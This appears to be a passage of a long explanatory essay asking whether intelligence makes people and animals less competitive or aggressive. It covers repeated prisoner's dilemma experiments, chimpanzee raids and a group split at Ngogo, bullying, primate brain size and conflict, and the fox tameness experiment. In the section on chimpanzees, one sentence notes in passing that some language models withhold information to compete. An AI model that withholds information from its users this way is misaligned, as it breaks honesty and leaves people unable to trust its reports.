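The records allow a rough check on whether intelligence restrains outbursts but not planned violence. Robbers use force for gain, so if this were true, we might expect men convicted of robbery to score higher on intelligence than men convicted of assault. They scored slightly lower, averaging 3.6 against 3.8. There is no sign here that more intelligent men turn to planned violence instead, though good planners would presumably also be less likely to get caught.

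None of this evidence measures competitive drive. A man with a high intelligence score may have no criminal convictions because he can get what he wants by earning it or by out-negotiating someone else. Experiments that control the consequences of acting selfishly can help show whether intelligence changes what people want or only how they get it.

### Why a selfish player might cooperate

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used a version with these payoffs, in points that they later converted to money:

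| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | Player 48, partner 48 | Player 12, partner 50 |
| **Player defects** | Player 50, partner 12 | Player 25, partner 25 |

A player always scores more by defecting: 50 points instead of 48 if the partner cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the partner defects. Compared with mutual cooperation, defecting on a cooperator gains the player 2 points and loses the partner 36. The game therefore tests competitive behaviour, since the defector gains by making the partner worse off, but not aggression, since nobody threatens or injures anyone.

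If the two players meet only once, a player who cares only about points should defect. That can change if they might meet again. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another round with the same partner, and that the partner uses permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round. The player can either keep cooperating or defect.

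- Cooperating throughout earns 48 in every round, for an expected total of 48/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now earns 50 in this round and 25 in every later one, for an expected total of 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 48/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 48 ≥ 50 − 25δ, so δ ≥ 2/25 = 0.08.

An 8% chance of another round is therefore enough to keep two entirely selfish players cooperating, as long as each expects the other to retaliate. The threat of retaliation is believable because once both players expect defection, neither gains by cooperating alone.

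In practice a player doesn't know what the partner will do. Some partners may simply always defect, and a player who cooperates with one of them gets 12 in the first round instead of 25, a loss of 13. Suppose every partner either uses permanent retaliation or always defects. Cooperation then pays only if there are enough retaliators, and the number needed depends on how long the game is likely to last:

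| Chance of another round (δ) | Expected further rounds | Expected later loss from defecting on a retaliator | Share of retaliators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperation never pays |
| 0.08 | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 23 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 69 | 16% |

Proto and colleagues ran the repeated game with a 0.5 and a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round. Selfish players could sustain cooperation at either probability, but at 0.5 they would need more than twice as many partners willing to cooperate.

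### What the high-scoring groups did differently

The participants, students at the University of Warwick, first took a Raven test, a set of picture puzzles that measures reasoning. Two days later, the half with higher scores played in one session and the half with lower scores in another. In nearly all sessions, the researchers didn't mention the scores. Each student played many games, each with a new partner.

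When the chance of another round was 0.75, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often in the first few games. Cooperation then rose to 80% to 90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring groups.

The two groups' first moves did not differ significantly, although we would expect the high scorers to cooperate more from the start if they were simply kinder. Their stated motives did not differ significantly either when the researchers asked students whether they cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice.

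Low scorers were more likely than high scorers to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 extra points but risked ending cooperation, which was worth 23 points a round more than mutual defection. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. A few more lapses can do a lot of damage because partners respond to them. High scorers were no more forgiving, and if anything they answered defection with defection slightly more often.

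Other games support this explanation. In Stag Hunt, a player who abandons a cooperating partner immediately drops from 48 points to 25, so players have no immediate gain to tempt them. High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally in that game, but the gap returned in a game where a player could gain 4 points immediately by breaking a compromise. Intelligence seems to have mattered when players had to weigh a gain now against a loss later.

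When the researchers mixed the groups, there was little sign that high scorers used their advantage to exploit low scorers. Low scorers cooperated more in mixed sessions than among themselves, and the two groups' earnings converged by the end. Being in a low-scoring session instead of a mixed one lowered a student's earnings by about 3 points a round, whatever their own score.

Personality had a different effect. Groups high in agreeableness, a trait that includes trust and altruism, cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of that advantage later faded. Groups of highly conscientious students cooperated less from the start, apparently because conscientious people tend to be cautious and cooperation is risky. So thinking carefully about the future can also make people less cooperative if they expect a partner to let them down.

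When the chance of another round was 0.5, the gap between high and low scorers largely disappeared. Both groups cooperated little, except in one high-scoring session where cooperation rose. This fits the calculation above, in which cooperation at 0.5 is possible but requires many more willing partners. That session may have had enough of them by chance. With only four high-scoring sessions at 0.5, it's hard to say how unusual it was.

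### When there is no future, or little trust

A one-off game has no later rounds, so foresight gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* (2013) suggests that more intelligent people better understand what makes defection rational in a laboratory game. If so, intelligence made them more selfish in this setting.

People who readily give money to a stranger tend to cooperate more in one-off games, but strong reasoning counteracts this. Generous people who reason well cooperate about as often as less generous people who reason poorly. But when the same people first play a repeated game, those who reason better tend to cooperate more.

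Repeated play isn't enough to sustain cooperation if players distrust each other. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Higher scorers had less trust in partners with lower scores. This is somewhat reasonable, since a player who expects a partner to lapse has less to gain from cooperating. But the distrust may have been partly self-defeating, because low scorers in the earlier mixed sessions cooperated more when they played with high scorers.

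Lambrecht and colleagues also tested a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which two players gain only if they settle on the same outcome, but each prefers a different one. When the two outcomes were fairly equal, higher scorers tried to force the one they preferred, and coordination suffered, but when the outcomes were more unequal, they conceded. It would be hard to explain both results by saying that intelligence simply weakens or strengthens competitive drive.

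### Means and motives

Most of this evidence suggests that intelligence affects how players pursue their goals more than what those goals are. A selfish player who reasoned well would also cooperate when the game was likely to continue, retaliate against defectors, and defect when there was no next round. If high scorers had cared more about their partners, they should have cooperated more in one-off games too.

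The evidence that motives stay the same is weaker. It comes from first moves and two questions about why people cooperate, and it covers less than an hour of play in games where students earned about £20 on average. Over years, people who cooperate because it benefits them might come to value cooperation for its own sake. Proto and colleagues found that high scorers took longer to defect than to cooperate, which suggests that cooperation had become their default. This could be how such a change in motives starts.

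A default of cooperating can still depend on the incentive that created it. One way to check is to tell players which round will be the last. In prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round, cooperation usually collapses in that round, among both good and poor reasoners.

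## Planning, deception and coalitions: when cognition adds ways to compete

A monkey that foresees retaliation may leave its neighbour's fig alone, or it may work out how to take the fig without provoking retaliation. In the earlier example, a far-sighted monkey gave up a fig worth 3 because it estimated the harm from retaliation at 4. If it waits until the neighbour's relatives have only a one-in-five chance of finding out, the expected harm drops to 0.8, and the fig is worth taking again. A monkey that remembers who is related to whom, and notices who can see it, will find more of these opportunities.

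### Competing by wits

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is that primates became clever because of this kind of competition. The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten popularised the name in a 1988 book. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* describes a version in which human brains grew largely because individuals competed intensely for social and reproductive success. If this is right, it would be surprising for cleverness to have made people uncompetitive.

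There are rival hypotheses, though. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) start from the observation that every main hypothesis about large primate brains has sound evidence behind it. And even if a skill evolved for competing, animals can use it for other things.

*Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* reports a test of whether six lemur species preferred to steal food when a human competitor couldn't see them. Species that live in larger groups did better on this test, but not on a test of inhibitory control. Brain size predicted neither score.

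Chimpanzees can use their knowledge of what others see to compete with each other. In experiments that Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one competed for two pieces of food, one of which only the low-ranking animal could see. The low-ranking animal tended to go for that piece. This helped it get food without a clash, so there was less fighting but no less competition. Withholding information can have the same effect, and some language models do that too.

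Deception can also cause aggression. Byrne and Whiten described a young baboon that watched an adult female dig up food and then screamed as if she had hurt him. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the food. He may not have understood what his mother believed, since he could have learned that screaming near food helps him get it. But in 2004 Byrne and Nadia Corp found that primates with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, deceive each other more often, so deception seems to be related to brain size.

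### Coalitions in primates and dolphins

Animals can also compete by forming coalitions, in which two or more act together against another. A long-lasting coalition is called an alliance. Choosing allies well seems demanding because an animal has to know how the others get on with each other. In a group of ten males, each male has nine relationships of his own, but there are 36 more among the other nine.

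If keeping track of these relationships were the main obstacle, primates with larger brains should form more coalitions. Bissonnette, Franz and colleagues (2014) tested this in 86 groups from 38 species in *Socioecology, but not cognition, predicts male coalitions across primates*. After accounting for how closely the species are related, they found that neither braincase volume nor relative neocortex size predicted how often males formed coalitions. Coalitions were more common in species with more males per group and less intense contest competition. One possible reason is that males tolerate each other less under intense competition, which makes cooperation harder.

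This is good evidence that larger brains don't make male primates form coalitions more often. Coalitions may still require some cognition, because even the smallest-brained species in the sample may have enough. Brain size is also an imperfect measure of cognition, as the lemurs show. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* found that a broader measure of social complexity, which covers coordination and foraging decisions, rises with absolute brain size. Larger-brained primates may therefore have more complex social lives without forming more male coalitions.

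In a later review, Bissonnette and her co-authors ask whether simple rules could produce coalitions that look clever. One such rule is to support whoever is winning. An animal that follows it needs to watch only the current fight and can ignore the 36 relationships.

Bottlenose dolphins form some of the most complex alliances outside our own species. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, males work in pairs or trios to herd a female, often by threatening her, and keep other males away. These teams belong to larger alliances, usually of 4 to 14 males, that steal females from rivals and defend against theft. The larger alliances sometimes help each other. Richard Connor and colleagues reported in 2022 that males with stronger ties to other alliances spent more time with females.

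The dolphins also seem to remember who helps them. In a 2021 study, Stephanie King and colleagues played recordings of males' whistles to other males. Males responded most strongly to the whistles of those that had consistently helped them, even if they weren't close companions.

So memory and cooperation give these male dolphins a better way to compete for mates, at the females' expense. But the alliances don't conquer territory, and they don't usually kill rivals. They also aren't universal in the species. Males off Sarasota, Florida, mostly form pairs, and researchers found no comparable alliances in Scotland's Moray Firth. Dolphins in all three places presumably have similar cognitive capacity, so local conditions must influence whether males use it to form alliances.

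### Reactive and proactive aggression can evolve separately

Planning matters most for proactive aggression. Wrangham (2018) argues in *Two types of aggression in human evolution* that proactive and reactive aggression differ in their triggers, neural pathways, development and function. He thinks humans have a high tendency towards proactive aggression, like chimpanzees but unlike bonobos, and a low tendency towards reactive aggression, more like bonobos.

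In a 2019 interview with the Harvard Gazette, Wrangham explains how evolution could produce high proactive aggression alongside low reactive aggression. He says that both kinds involve the same parts of the brain but with different wiring between them, so natural selection can change one without the other. The rats he mentions are better evidence for this, because breeders can make them high in proactive aggression but low in reactive aggression. Different wiring alone wouldn't prove that the two can evolve separately, since the same genes might affect both circuits.

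If Wrangham is right, a species can be peaceful within its groups and still kill in planned attacks. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) cites a comparison in which fights between two individuals were 100 to 1,000 times rarer among humans than among chimpanzees or bonobos. Counting only those fights would place humans among the least aggressive apes, because it would leave out war.

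### How a chimpanzee raid works

Chimpanzee raids on neighbouring groups are the best-studied case of organised killing in a non-human primate. A raid begins with a patrol, in which chimpanzees walk in single file to the edge of their territory or beyond, sniffing the ground and stopping to listen for neighbours. If they detect a possible victim, they stalk it silently.

Whether chimpanzees attack depends heavily on how many are on each side. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, found that attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. In an earlier experiment, Wilson and two colleagues played the call of an unfamiliar male through a loudspeaker. Parties with at least three males usually called back and approached together, while smaller parties tended to keep quiet.

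A large advantage makes attacking less risky. Suppose that an injury counts as a loss of 10 and a successful attack gains each attacker 1. In an even fight with a 50% risk of injury, the expected loss is 5, which is more than the possible gain. If eight attackers can pin down one victim and each has a 2% risk of injury, the expected loss is only 0.2. Attacking is now worthwhile, even though the attackers want the prize no more than before. Wilson's *Why Chimpanzees Kill*, in Scientific American, similarly links lethal aggression to imbalances of power that let one side kill at little risk to itself.

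The attack starts as soon as the raiders reach the victim and usually lasts 10 to 20 minutes. *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'* (Larson, 2026) describes one that the primatologist Aaron Sandel watched in 2019 at Ngogo, a research site in Uganda's Kibale National Park. A patrol of about 13 adults arrived as daylight was fading. Three surrounded a male called Basie, who jumped from his tree. Ten then piled onto him and bit him, and he died of his injuries.

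The gains can take years to appear. Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them from an area to the north-east. In 2009 they took over 6.4 square kilometres there and so enlarged their territory by 22%. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after it:

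| | Before expansion | After expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance of an infant dying before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Expected offspring reaching age three, for a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

More food per female could explain both changes, and fewer infants may also have died in attacks because there were fewer hostile neighbours. The researchers checked whether the forest had become more fruitful, but the share of trees in fruit had not risen. Still, the study covers one expansion by one group, with no comparison group. Infants' estimated risk of death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as afterwards, but the data are compatible with anything from 1.5 to 21.5 times.

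Males of the group fathered all the infants, so the males who did most of the killing shared in the gain, though a male who stayed at home presumably would have too. The study shows that successful raids can benefit the group, but not that the chimpanzees foresaw this. They may attack because they dislike strangers and feel safe in a crowd.

### Whether people cause the killings

Some researchers blame humans for the violence. Feeding wild chimpanzees or destroying nearby forest might crowd them together and make them fight. If so, the killings would reveal little about how chimpanzees behave when people leave them alone.

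To test this, Wilson and colleagues gathered five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities. The records included 152 killings, of which researchers had seen 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. Killing rates were unrelated to the measures of human impact, but were higher in communities with more males and where chimpanzees lived at higher density.

The anthropologist Brian Ferguson disputes the conclusion that chimpanzee raids are adaptive. In Scientific American's *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are "Adaptive"*, he accepts that chimpanzees fight over resources but argues that human disruption generally causes the most intense conflicts. Horgan (2025), in *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes*, agrees with him. Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, finds some support both for the view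 that war has deep evolutionary roots and for the view that it is recent.

Ngogo is a difficult case for Ferguson. Researchers never fed the chimpanzees there, and no human settlement borders their territory, yet the chimpanzees kill neighbours unusually often. Human disturbance may make violence worse in some places, but violence doesn't seem to require it.

Numbers and density don't fully explain killing rates either. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports that a community at Loango in Gabon, with only seven or eight adult males, killed 0.8 neighbours a year, a rate second only to Ngogo's 1.38. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that killings at Taï in Ivory Coast remained rare even when the population was denser than it is now. The chimpanzees at Ngogo probably aren't much cleverer than those at Taï, so differences in cognitive capacity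 are a poor explanation for how often chimpanzees kill.

### When former companions become targets

The Ngogo chimpanzees later split into two groups, and one raided the other. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the change through 30 years of observations. Two clusters began avoiding each other in 2015 and had become separate groups, called Western and Central, by 2018. Over the next seven years, the Western chimpanzees made 24 attacks on the Central group and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants.

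Central had 107 chimpanzees and Western had 83, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). So a smaller group can successfully raid a larger one if its raiders find victims alone or in small parties. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) puts the resulting death rate in Central at about 3.4% of its members a year, more than 30 times the median for other chimpanzee populations.

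Many of the victims had groomed, eaten and patrolled with their attackers for years. Dunn (2026) reports in *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* that two males, Morton and Garrison, were friends before the split. Afterward, Garrison belonged to the Western group and Morton to the Central group. Western chimpanzees killed Morton in 2024. Remembering individuals can prevent fights within a group, but Morton's long acquaintance with the Western chimpanzees did not protect him after the split.

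Nobody knows why the group split. Wilson told Mongabay that competition for food or territory might have played a part, while Sandel's first hunch is that food wasn't short. Both men also have doubts about the label "civil war", in Wilson's case because neither side was trying to hold the group together.

### Bullies who read minds

Human bullying is an example of using social skill to dominate members of one's own group. Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999), in *Social cognition and bullying*, tested 193 children aged 7 to 10 on how well they understood what story characters thought and felt. Children who led the bullying scored higher than their helpers, the victims and the children who defended victims. This contradicted the stereotype of the bully as an oaf who doesn't understand other people.

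Skill at reading minds could help a ringleader find a hurtful taunt or keep followers loyal. But the researchers tested the children only once, so leading a gang might also have given ringleaders practice at reading minds.

Shakoor and colleagues (2012) later tested how well 2,232 British five-year-olds could read minds, then asked about bullying when the children were 12. Those who had been worse at reading minds were more likely to become bullies, victims or both. For those who only bullied, the link disappeared when the researchers accounted for IQ, family circumstances and other factors. This suggests that being good at reading minds doesn't turn children into bullies.

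The two studies are compatible, because Sutton and colleagues separated ringleaders from followers and Shakoor and colleagues did not. Understanding others may help a child who wants to dominate them, but most children who understand others have no wish to bully. Research on proactive and reactive aggression fits this too. According to *The Short-Term Influence of Sibling Proactive and Reactive Aggression*, young people who use proactive aggression are more likely to be popular and show leadership, while those who use reactive aggression are more likely to be impulsive and rejected by their peers.

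### Making peace with the same skills

Knowing who is friends with whom also helps animals end fights. In 1979, Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen reported that chimpanzees at a Dutch zoo often sought out their opponents soon after a fight and kissed or embraced them. This behavior, called reconciliation, can save a valuable relationship. It requires the animals to remember whom they fought and to approach someone who has just hurt them.

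Other group members may also intervene in fights. In one chimpanzee group at Mahale in Tanzania, two males tried to separate the alpha male, Pimu, from a rival he had bitten. In pigtailed macaques, a few high-ranking males regularly break up other monkeys' fights, a behavior researchers call policing. Jessica Flack and colleagues tested its effects by temporarily removing these males from a captive group. Aggression increased, and the remaining monkeys groomed and played with fewer partners. The removed males had evidently been reducing aggression without making the other monkeys less able to fight.

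Something similar may have happened at Ngogo. Five older males and one adult female died in 2014, a year before the two clusters began avoiding each other. The primatologist Jacob Negrey told Larson that those males had strong ties throughout the community. An analysis of Jane Goodall's records found the same pattern of deaths before a chimpanzee group at Gombe in Tanzania split in the 1970s. Two cases can't establish a cause, especially as Ngogo also had a new alpha male in 2015 and an epidemic that killed 25 chimpanzees in 2017.

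Peace inside a group can also make it more dangerous to others. UT Austin published a photograph, taken before the split, of chimpanzees from the two clusters embracing before they face off with outsiders. The embrace may have calmed them and strengthened their bonds, but it also prepared them to confront their neighbours together.

### How much cognition organised violence requires

Ants wage war with brains of roughly 250,000 neurons, compared with tens of billions in a chimpanzee. Neighbouring colonies of pavement ants fight border battles involving thousands of workers. A worker that finds enemies can recruit nestmates by scent and touch, and each worker attacks ants that smell of another colony, so no ant has to plan the battle or know who is fighting whom.

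Even exploiting an advantage in numbers needs little thought. The biologist Bert Hölldobler studied a species of honeypot ant in the Arizona desert whose rival colonies hold tournaments. Hundreds of workers stand on stretched legs and display at each other, mostly without injury. If one colony is much weaker, the stronger one may raid its nest, kill or drive off the queen and carry away the young. Hölldobler suggested that workers might judge the enemy's strength from how often they meet enemies instead of nestmates.

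Honeypot ant raids are broadly similar to chimpanzee raids, in that the raiders assess numbers, attack and gain something from it. Natural selection has built this strategy into the ants' responses, so organised violence against outsiders is not by itself a sign of cognitive capacity. Cognition may still help chimpanzees choose a good moment to attack or remember where their neighbours feed.

Killing a chosen member of one's own group is harder than killing any available outsider, because the attackers have to agree on a victim, find out who will take part and prevent the victim from gathering allies first. Wrangham reviewed 13 severe gang attacks by chimpanzees on males of their own group and found little sign that they could do this. In four of the five attacks that observers saw from the beginning, the victim had walked up to the attackers. Some attacks lasted more than two hours, and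 some victims had defenders. The alpha male was an attacker six times and the victim only three times, so gang attacks weren't a dependable way to get rid of a bully.

Hunter-gatherers can kill a member of their own community much more safely than chimpanzees can. The community agrees that a man should die and often delegates the killing to one of his own relatives, who ambushes him. Wrangham argues that this requires language, or at least an ability to share intentions that chimpanzees lack. Thirteen attacks, several known only from their aftermath, are a small sample from which to conclude that chimpanzees never conspire. Still, this kind of violence probably requires considerable cognitive capacity, because it's hard to see how a group could otherwise agree in secret on a particular victim.

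Planned killing by a group may also have made people less violent in daily life. A man who terrorises his neighbours takes a much greater risk if they can meet without him and plan his death. Wrangham proposes that humans domesticated themselves through such executions, which removed hot-tempered men over thousands of generations.

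## What sets a species' level of aggression: brain size, breeding and upbringing

Planning such executions took cognitive capacity, but if Wrangham is right, the executions changed inherited temperament over the generations. A species might therefore become less aggressive without becoming cleverer, or cleverer without becoming less aggressive. Comparing many species is one way to find out how closely the two traits are correlated.

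### Larger-brained primates have more conflict

The most direct comparison covers female primates. In *Large brains and groups associated with high rates of agonism in primates*, Cowl and Shultz (2017) tested whether larger brains reduce conflict. They gathered published records of conflict between adult females in 45 wild populations of 23 species. The records covered all agonism, from stepping aside for another female to biting her. Rates ranged from one event per female every 111 hours to one about every 20 minutes.

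Species with larger brains had more conflict. Cowl and Shultz related the square root of the hourly conflict rate to the base-10 logarithm of brain volume and found a slope of 0.62 (standard error 0.13). If each female of a species has 0.25 conflicts an hour, the square root is 0.5. For a species with twice the brain volume, the model adds 0.62 × 0.30 = 0.19 to that square root, which gives a predicted rate of about 0.47 conflicts an hour, nearly double.

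Part of the reason is that larger-brained primates tend to live in larger groups, where each female has more rivals. When Cowl and Shultz added group size to the model, the slope for brain volume fell to 0.43. In groups of the same size, doubling brain volume would raise the rate from 0.25 to about 0.40.

They also calculated how much conflict there was for each pair of females, which can give a very different picture. Here is an invented example:

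| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Females in the group | 5 | 21 |
| Conflicts per female per hour | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Possible opponents for each female | 4 | 20 |
| Conflicts per pair per hour | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A female in the large group is in more conflicts overall, but any two females clash half as often. In the real populations, Cowl and Shultz also found that conflict per female rose and conflict per pair fell as groups got larger. They suggest that females in large groups limit the harm from conflict by directing less aggression at each individual. That may be so, but conflict per pair would also fall without any restraint if a female in a large group spent less time near each of the others.

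Cowl and Shultz found no detectable relation between a species' brain size and conflict per pair. If larger brains made animals better at getting along, we would expect less conflict per pair in larger-brained species. The estimates leaned towards more conflict, but they were very uncertain, so a modest effect in either direction is still possible. They suggest at the end of the paper that large brains may help to reduce conflict between pairs, but their results don't show this.

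### What the correlation leaves open

In the University of Manchester's *Bigger brains help social primates to make up after a fight*, Cowl says that the increase in brain size is probably a consequence of intense competition in large groups. If so, a link between large brains and conflict would not show that large brains cause conflict or fail to reduce it. Large-brained primates might fight even more if they had smaller brains and lived in groups of the same size.

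The link might also have little to do with brains. Larger-brained primates usually have larger bodies, which need more food, and that alone is a reason to compete. The main results include only models in which every variable was statistically significant, and none of these combines brain volume with body size. They do include a link with the neocortex ratio, which compares the volume of the neocortex with that of all other brain tissue. This is some evidence that body size isn't the whole explanation. Oddly, though, including body size in another model changes the relation between group size and conflict from positive to negative, even though body size and group size were only weakly correlated in the sample.

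Cowl and Shultz also used one brain volume for each species, so their 45 populations provide only 23 different brain sizes. Their best-fitting model treated the populations as independent, which probably makes the slope look more certain than it is.

Conflict also varies a lot within a species. Female chacma baboons had between 0.81 and 2.9 conflicts an hour, depending on the population, though brains presumably differ little between populations. *Rates of agonism among female primates* (Wheeler, Scarry and Koenig, 2013) found that the number of competitors predicted conflict in 44 wild groups, and perhaps so did the time a species spends on the ground. Diet did not predict conflict, even though fruit grows in clumps worth fighting over.

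The results count against the simple prediction that larger-brained species will have less conflict, at least among female primates. It would still be wrong to say that large brains make primates quarrelsome.

### Is brain size a good measure of cognitive capacity?

The comparison is relevant to cognitive capacity only if species with larger brains are better at learning, remembering and planning, and there is some evidence that they are. In *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a test of 421 primates from 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup either immediately or after 15 or 30 seconds.

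Species with larger brains scored higher. The relation was weak across the full sample, where some species had only one or two animals, but it became stronger as the researchers removed those species. It was nearly perfect in the 11 species with at least ten animals. But the larger-brained species did better even when there was no delay, so the test probably measured attention as well as memory.

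Brain size relative to body size did not predict the scores. The usual measure is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its weight. The expected mass in grams is 0.12 × P^0.667, where P is body mass in grams. That gives 25 grams for a 3-kilogram monkey and about 164 grams for a 50-kilogram ape. If the monkey's brain weighs 70 grams and the ape's weighs 380, the monkey scores 2.8 and the ape 2.3. The monkey would therefore rank as cleverer by this measure, even though the ape would rank far above it by absolute brain size.

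The memory test supports using absolute brain size, the measure Cowl and Shultz used. But absolute brain size is hard to separate from body size. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) reports that body size accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size between primates.

Wartel and colleagues also showed that results in this field can easily change with the part of the brain measured. They tested every combination of six traits often used to explain brain size, such as group size and the share of fruit in the diet, on 40 primate species. The number of females in a group, one measure of social life, was unrelated to total brain size in 28 of the 32 models that included it, but was related to neocortex size in all 32.

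In *Beyond Brain Size*, Logan, Avin and colleagues doubt that such comparisons can work at all. Brains of the same size can contain different numbers of neurons, and a change in one small region can alter behaviour without noticeably affecting total brain size. They compare this with machine learning, where a program may play the board game Go better on more hardware but may gain even more from a better algorithm on the same hardware.

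Dunbar and Shultz, in *Four errors and a fallacy*, think the field's contradictions come mostly from badly posed questions. Fruit-eating, for example, could be the reason a species evolved a large brain, a way to meet that brain's energy needs, or a lucky by-product of having one. A model that compares how well diet and group size predict brain size can't distinguish these possibilities. The same problem applies to aggression, since conflict might be a cause of large brains, a result of them, or neither.

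Absolute brain size seems to be a rough guide to cognitive capacity when species differ greatly, as lemurs and gorillas do. It's much less reliable for comparing close relatives or for explaining a particular behaviour such as fighting.

### Killing across a thousand mammals

Cowl and Shultz had to combine studies that defined conflict in different ways, but deaths are easier to count. In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016) compiled records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. On average, members of the same species caused 0.3% of a species' deaths, and nearly 40% of the species had any such killings on record.

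They did not test brain size, and nothing in the pattern suggests it would explain much. Whales include the largest-brained animals on Earth, while hares and rabbits have small brains, but killing is uncommon in both groups (though killings at sea are presumably harder to observe). Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016), a blog post about the study, reports that the most violent species is the meerkat, a small mongoose, rather than an ape. Other meerkats cause more than 19% of meerkat deaths.

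Ancestry partly predicts lethal violence. Gómez and colleagues measured this with a statistic called Pagel's lambda, which is 0 if related species are no more alike than unrelated ones, and 1 if they are as alike as they would be if the trait had drifted at random down the family tree. For lethal violence it was about 0.6. A second statistic with the same reference points was only 0.09, so ancestry does have an influence, but its estimated strength depends on the measure. Related species share habitats and ways of life as well as genes, and any of these could make them similar.

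Species that live in groups also killed more of their own kind than solitary species did, and territorial species killed more than non-territorial ones. The finding about group living fits poorly with the idea that a complex social life makes animals gentle, although the simplest explanation is that animals in groups have more of their own kind within reach.

Gómez and colleagues predicted from our position in the family tree that about 2% of human deaths would be killings, roughly seven times the average for mammals. The evidence from prehistoric people matched this prediction. Killing was more common in most later periods, then in the last few centuries fell well below its earlier levels. Brain size is unlikely to explain both a rise and a fall within a few thousand years. Gómez and colleagues point to political organisation, since states that monopolise the use of force tend to have fewer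 killings than chiefdoms.

These percentages have two weaknesses as a measure of aggression. They include some deaths that involved no attack, such as those of infants whose mothers abandoned them. They also depend on what else kills the animals. If members of the same species cause 2 of every 100 deaths, and a predator that causes 50 of the others disappears, the percentage rises from 2% to 4% even though the animals are no more violent.

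### Breeding foxes for tameness

Comparisons between species can't isolate the effects of a change in aggression, but a breeding experiment comes closer. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, described its methods in *American Scientist* in 1999.

The founders were 30 male and 100 female foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke and hold it. The experimenters repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old, and then graded it. Foxes in the lowest grade fled or bit when someone touched them. Usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females were tame enough to be bred. Nobody trained the foxes, and their contact with people was brief, so that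 any change would have to be inherited.

By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. Trut's team called these pups the elite. They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% by the late 1990s. The team also bred a second line for aggression towards people. When they transplanted embryos between the two lines, the pups grew up to behave like their genetic parents rather than the mothers who had carried and raised them.

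The breeders selected foxes without considering how well they could learn or solve problems. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues tested whether fox pups could find hidden food by following a person's pointing and gaze. Tame pups did as well as dog puppies and better than pups from an ordinary farm population. The researchers concluded that this skill was a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. A frightened fox watches the person instead of looking for the food, so a change in temperament can raise a test score without improving reasoning. The tame foxes' gentleness probably made them better at understanding people, but a researcher who didn't know their history might have concluded the reverse.

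Critics have disputed the experiment's most famous claim, that selection for tameness alone produced floppy ears, white patches and curly tails. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the founders' ancestors came from fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the nineteenth century. Some of those foxes were already friendly and spotted. Trut's team rejected the criticism. Even if Lord is right, selection still increased tameness, but it started with farm foxes that earlier breeders may have made tamer than wild ones.

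A more important limit is that the selection test measured how foxes respond to a human hand, not their competitive drive. The experimenters were selecting against fear and reactive aggression towards people, and a fox that licks a visitor may still fight another fox over meat.

### Smaller brains in domestic animals

Farmers have similarly bred for docility for thousands of years, though less systematically, because docile animals are easier to keep. Most domestic mammals now have smaller brains than their wild relatives of the same body size. Pigs' brains are about a third smaller than those of wild boar. Ana Balcarcel and colleagues reported in 2021 that domestic cattle have brains about a quarter smaller than those of the aurochs, their extinct wild ancestor. Bullfighting cattle, which breeders select for aggression, have larger brains than dairy cattle.

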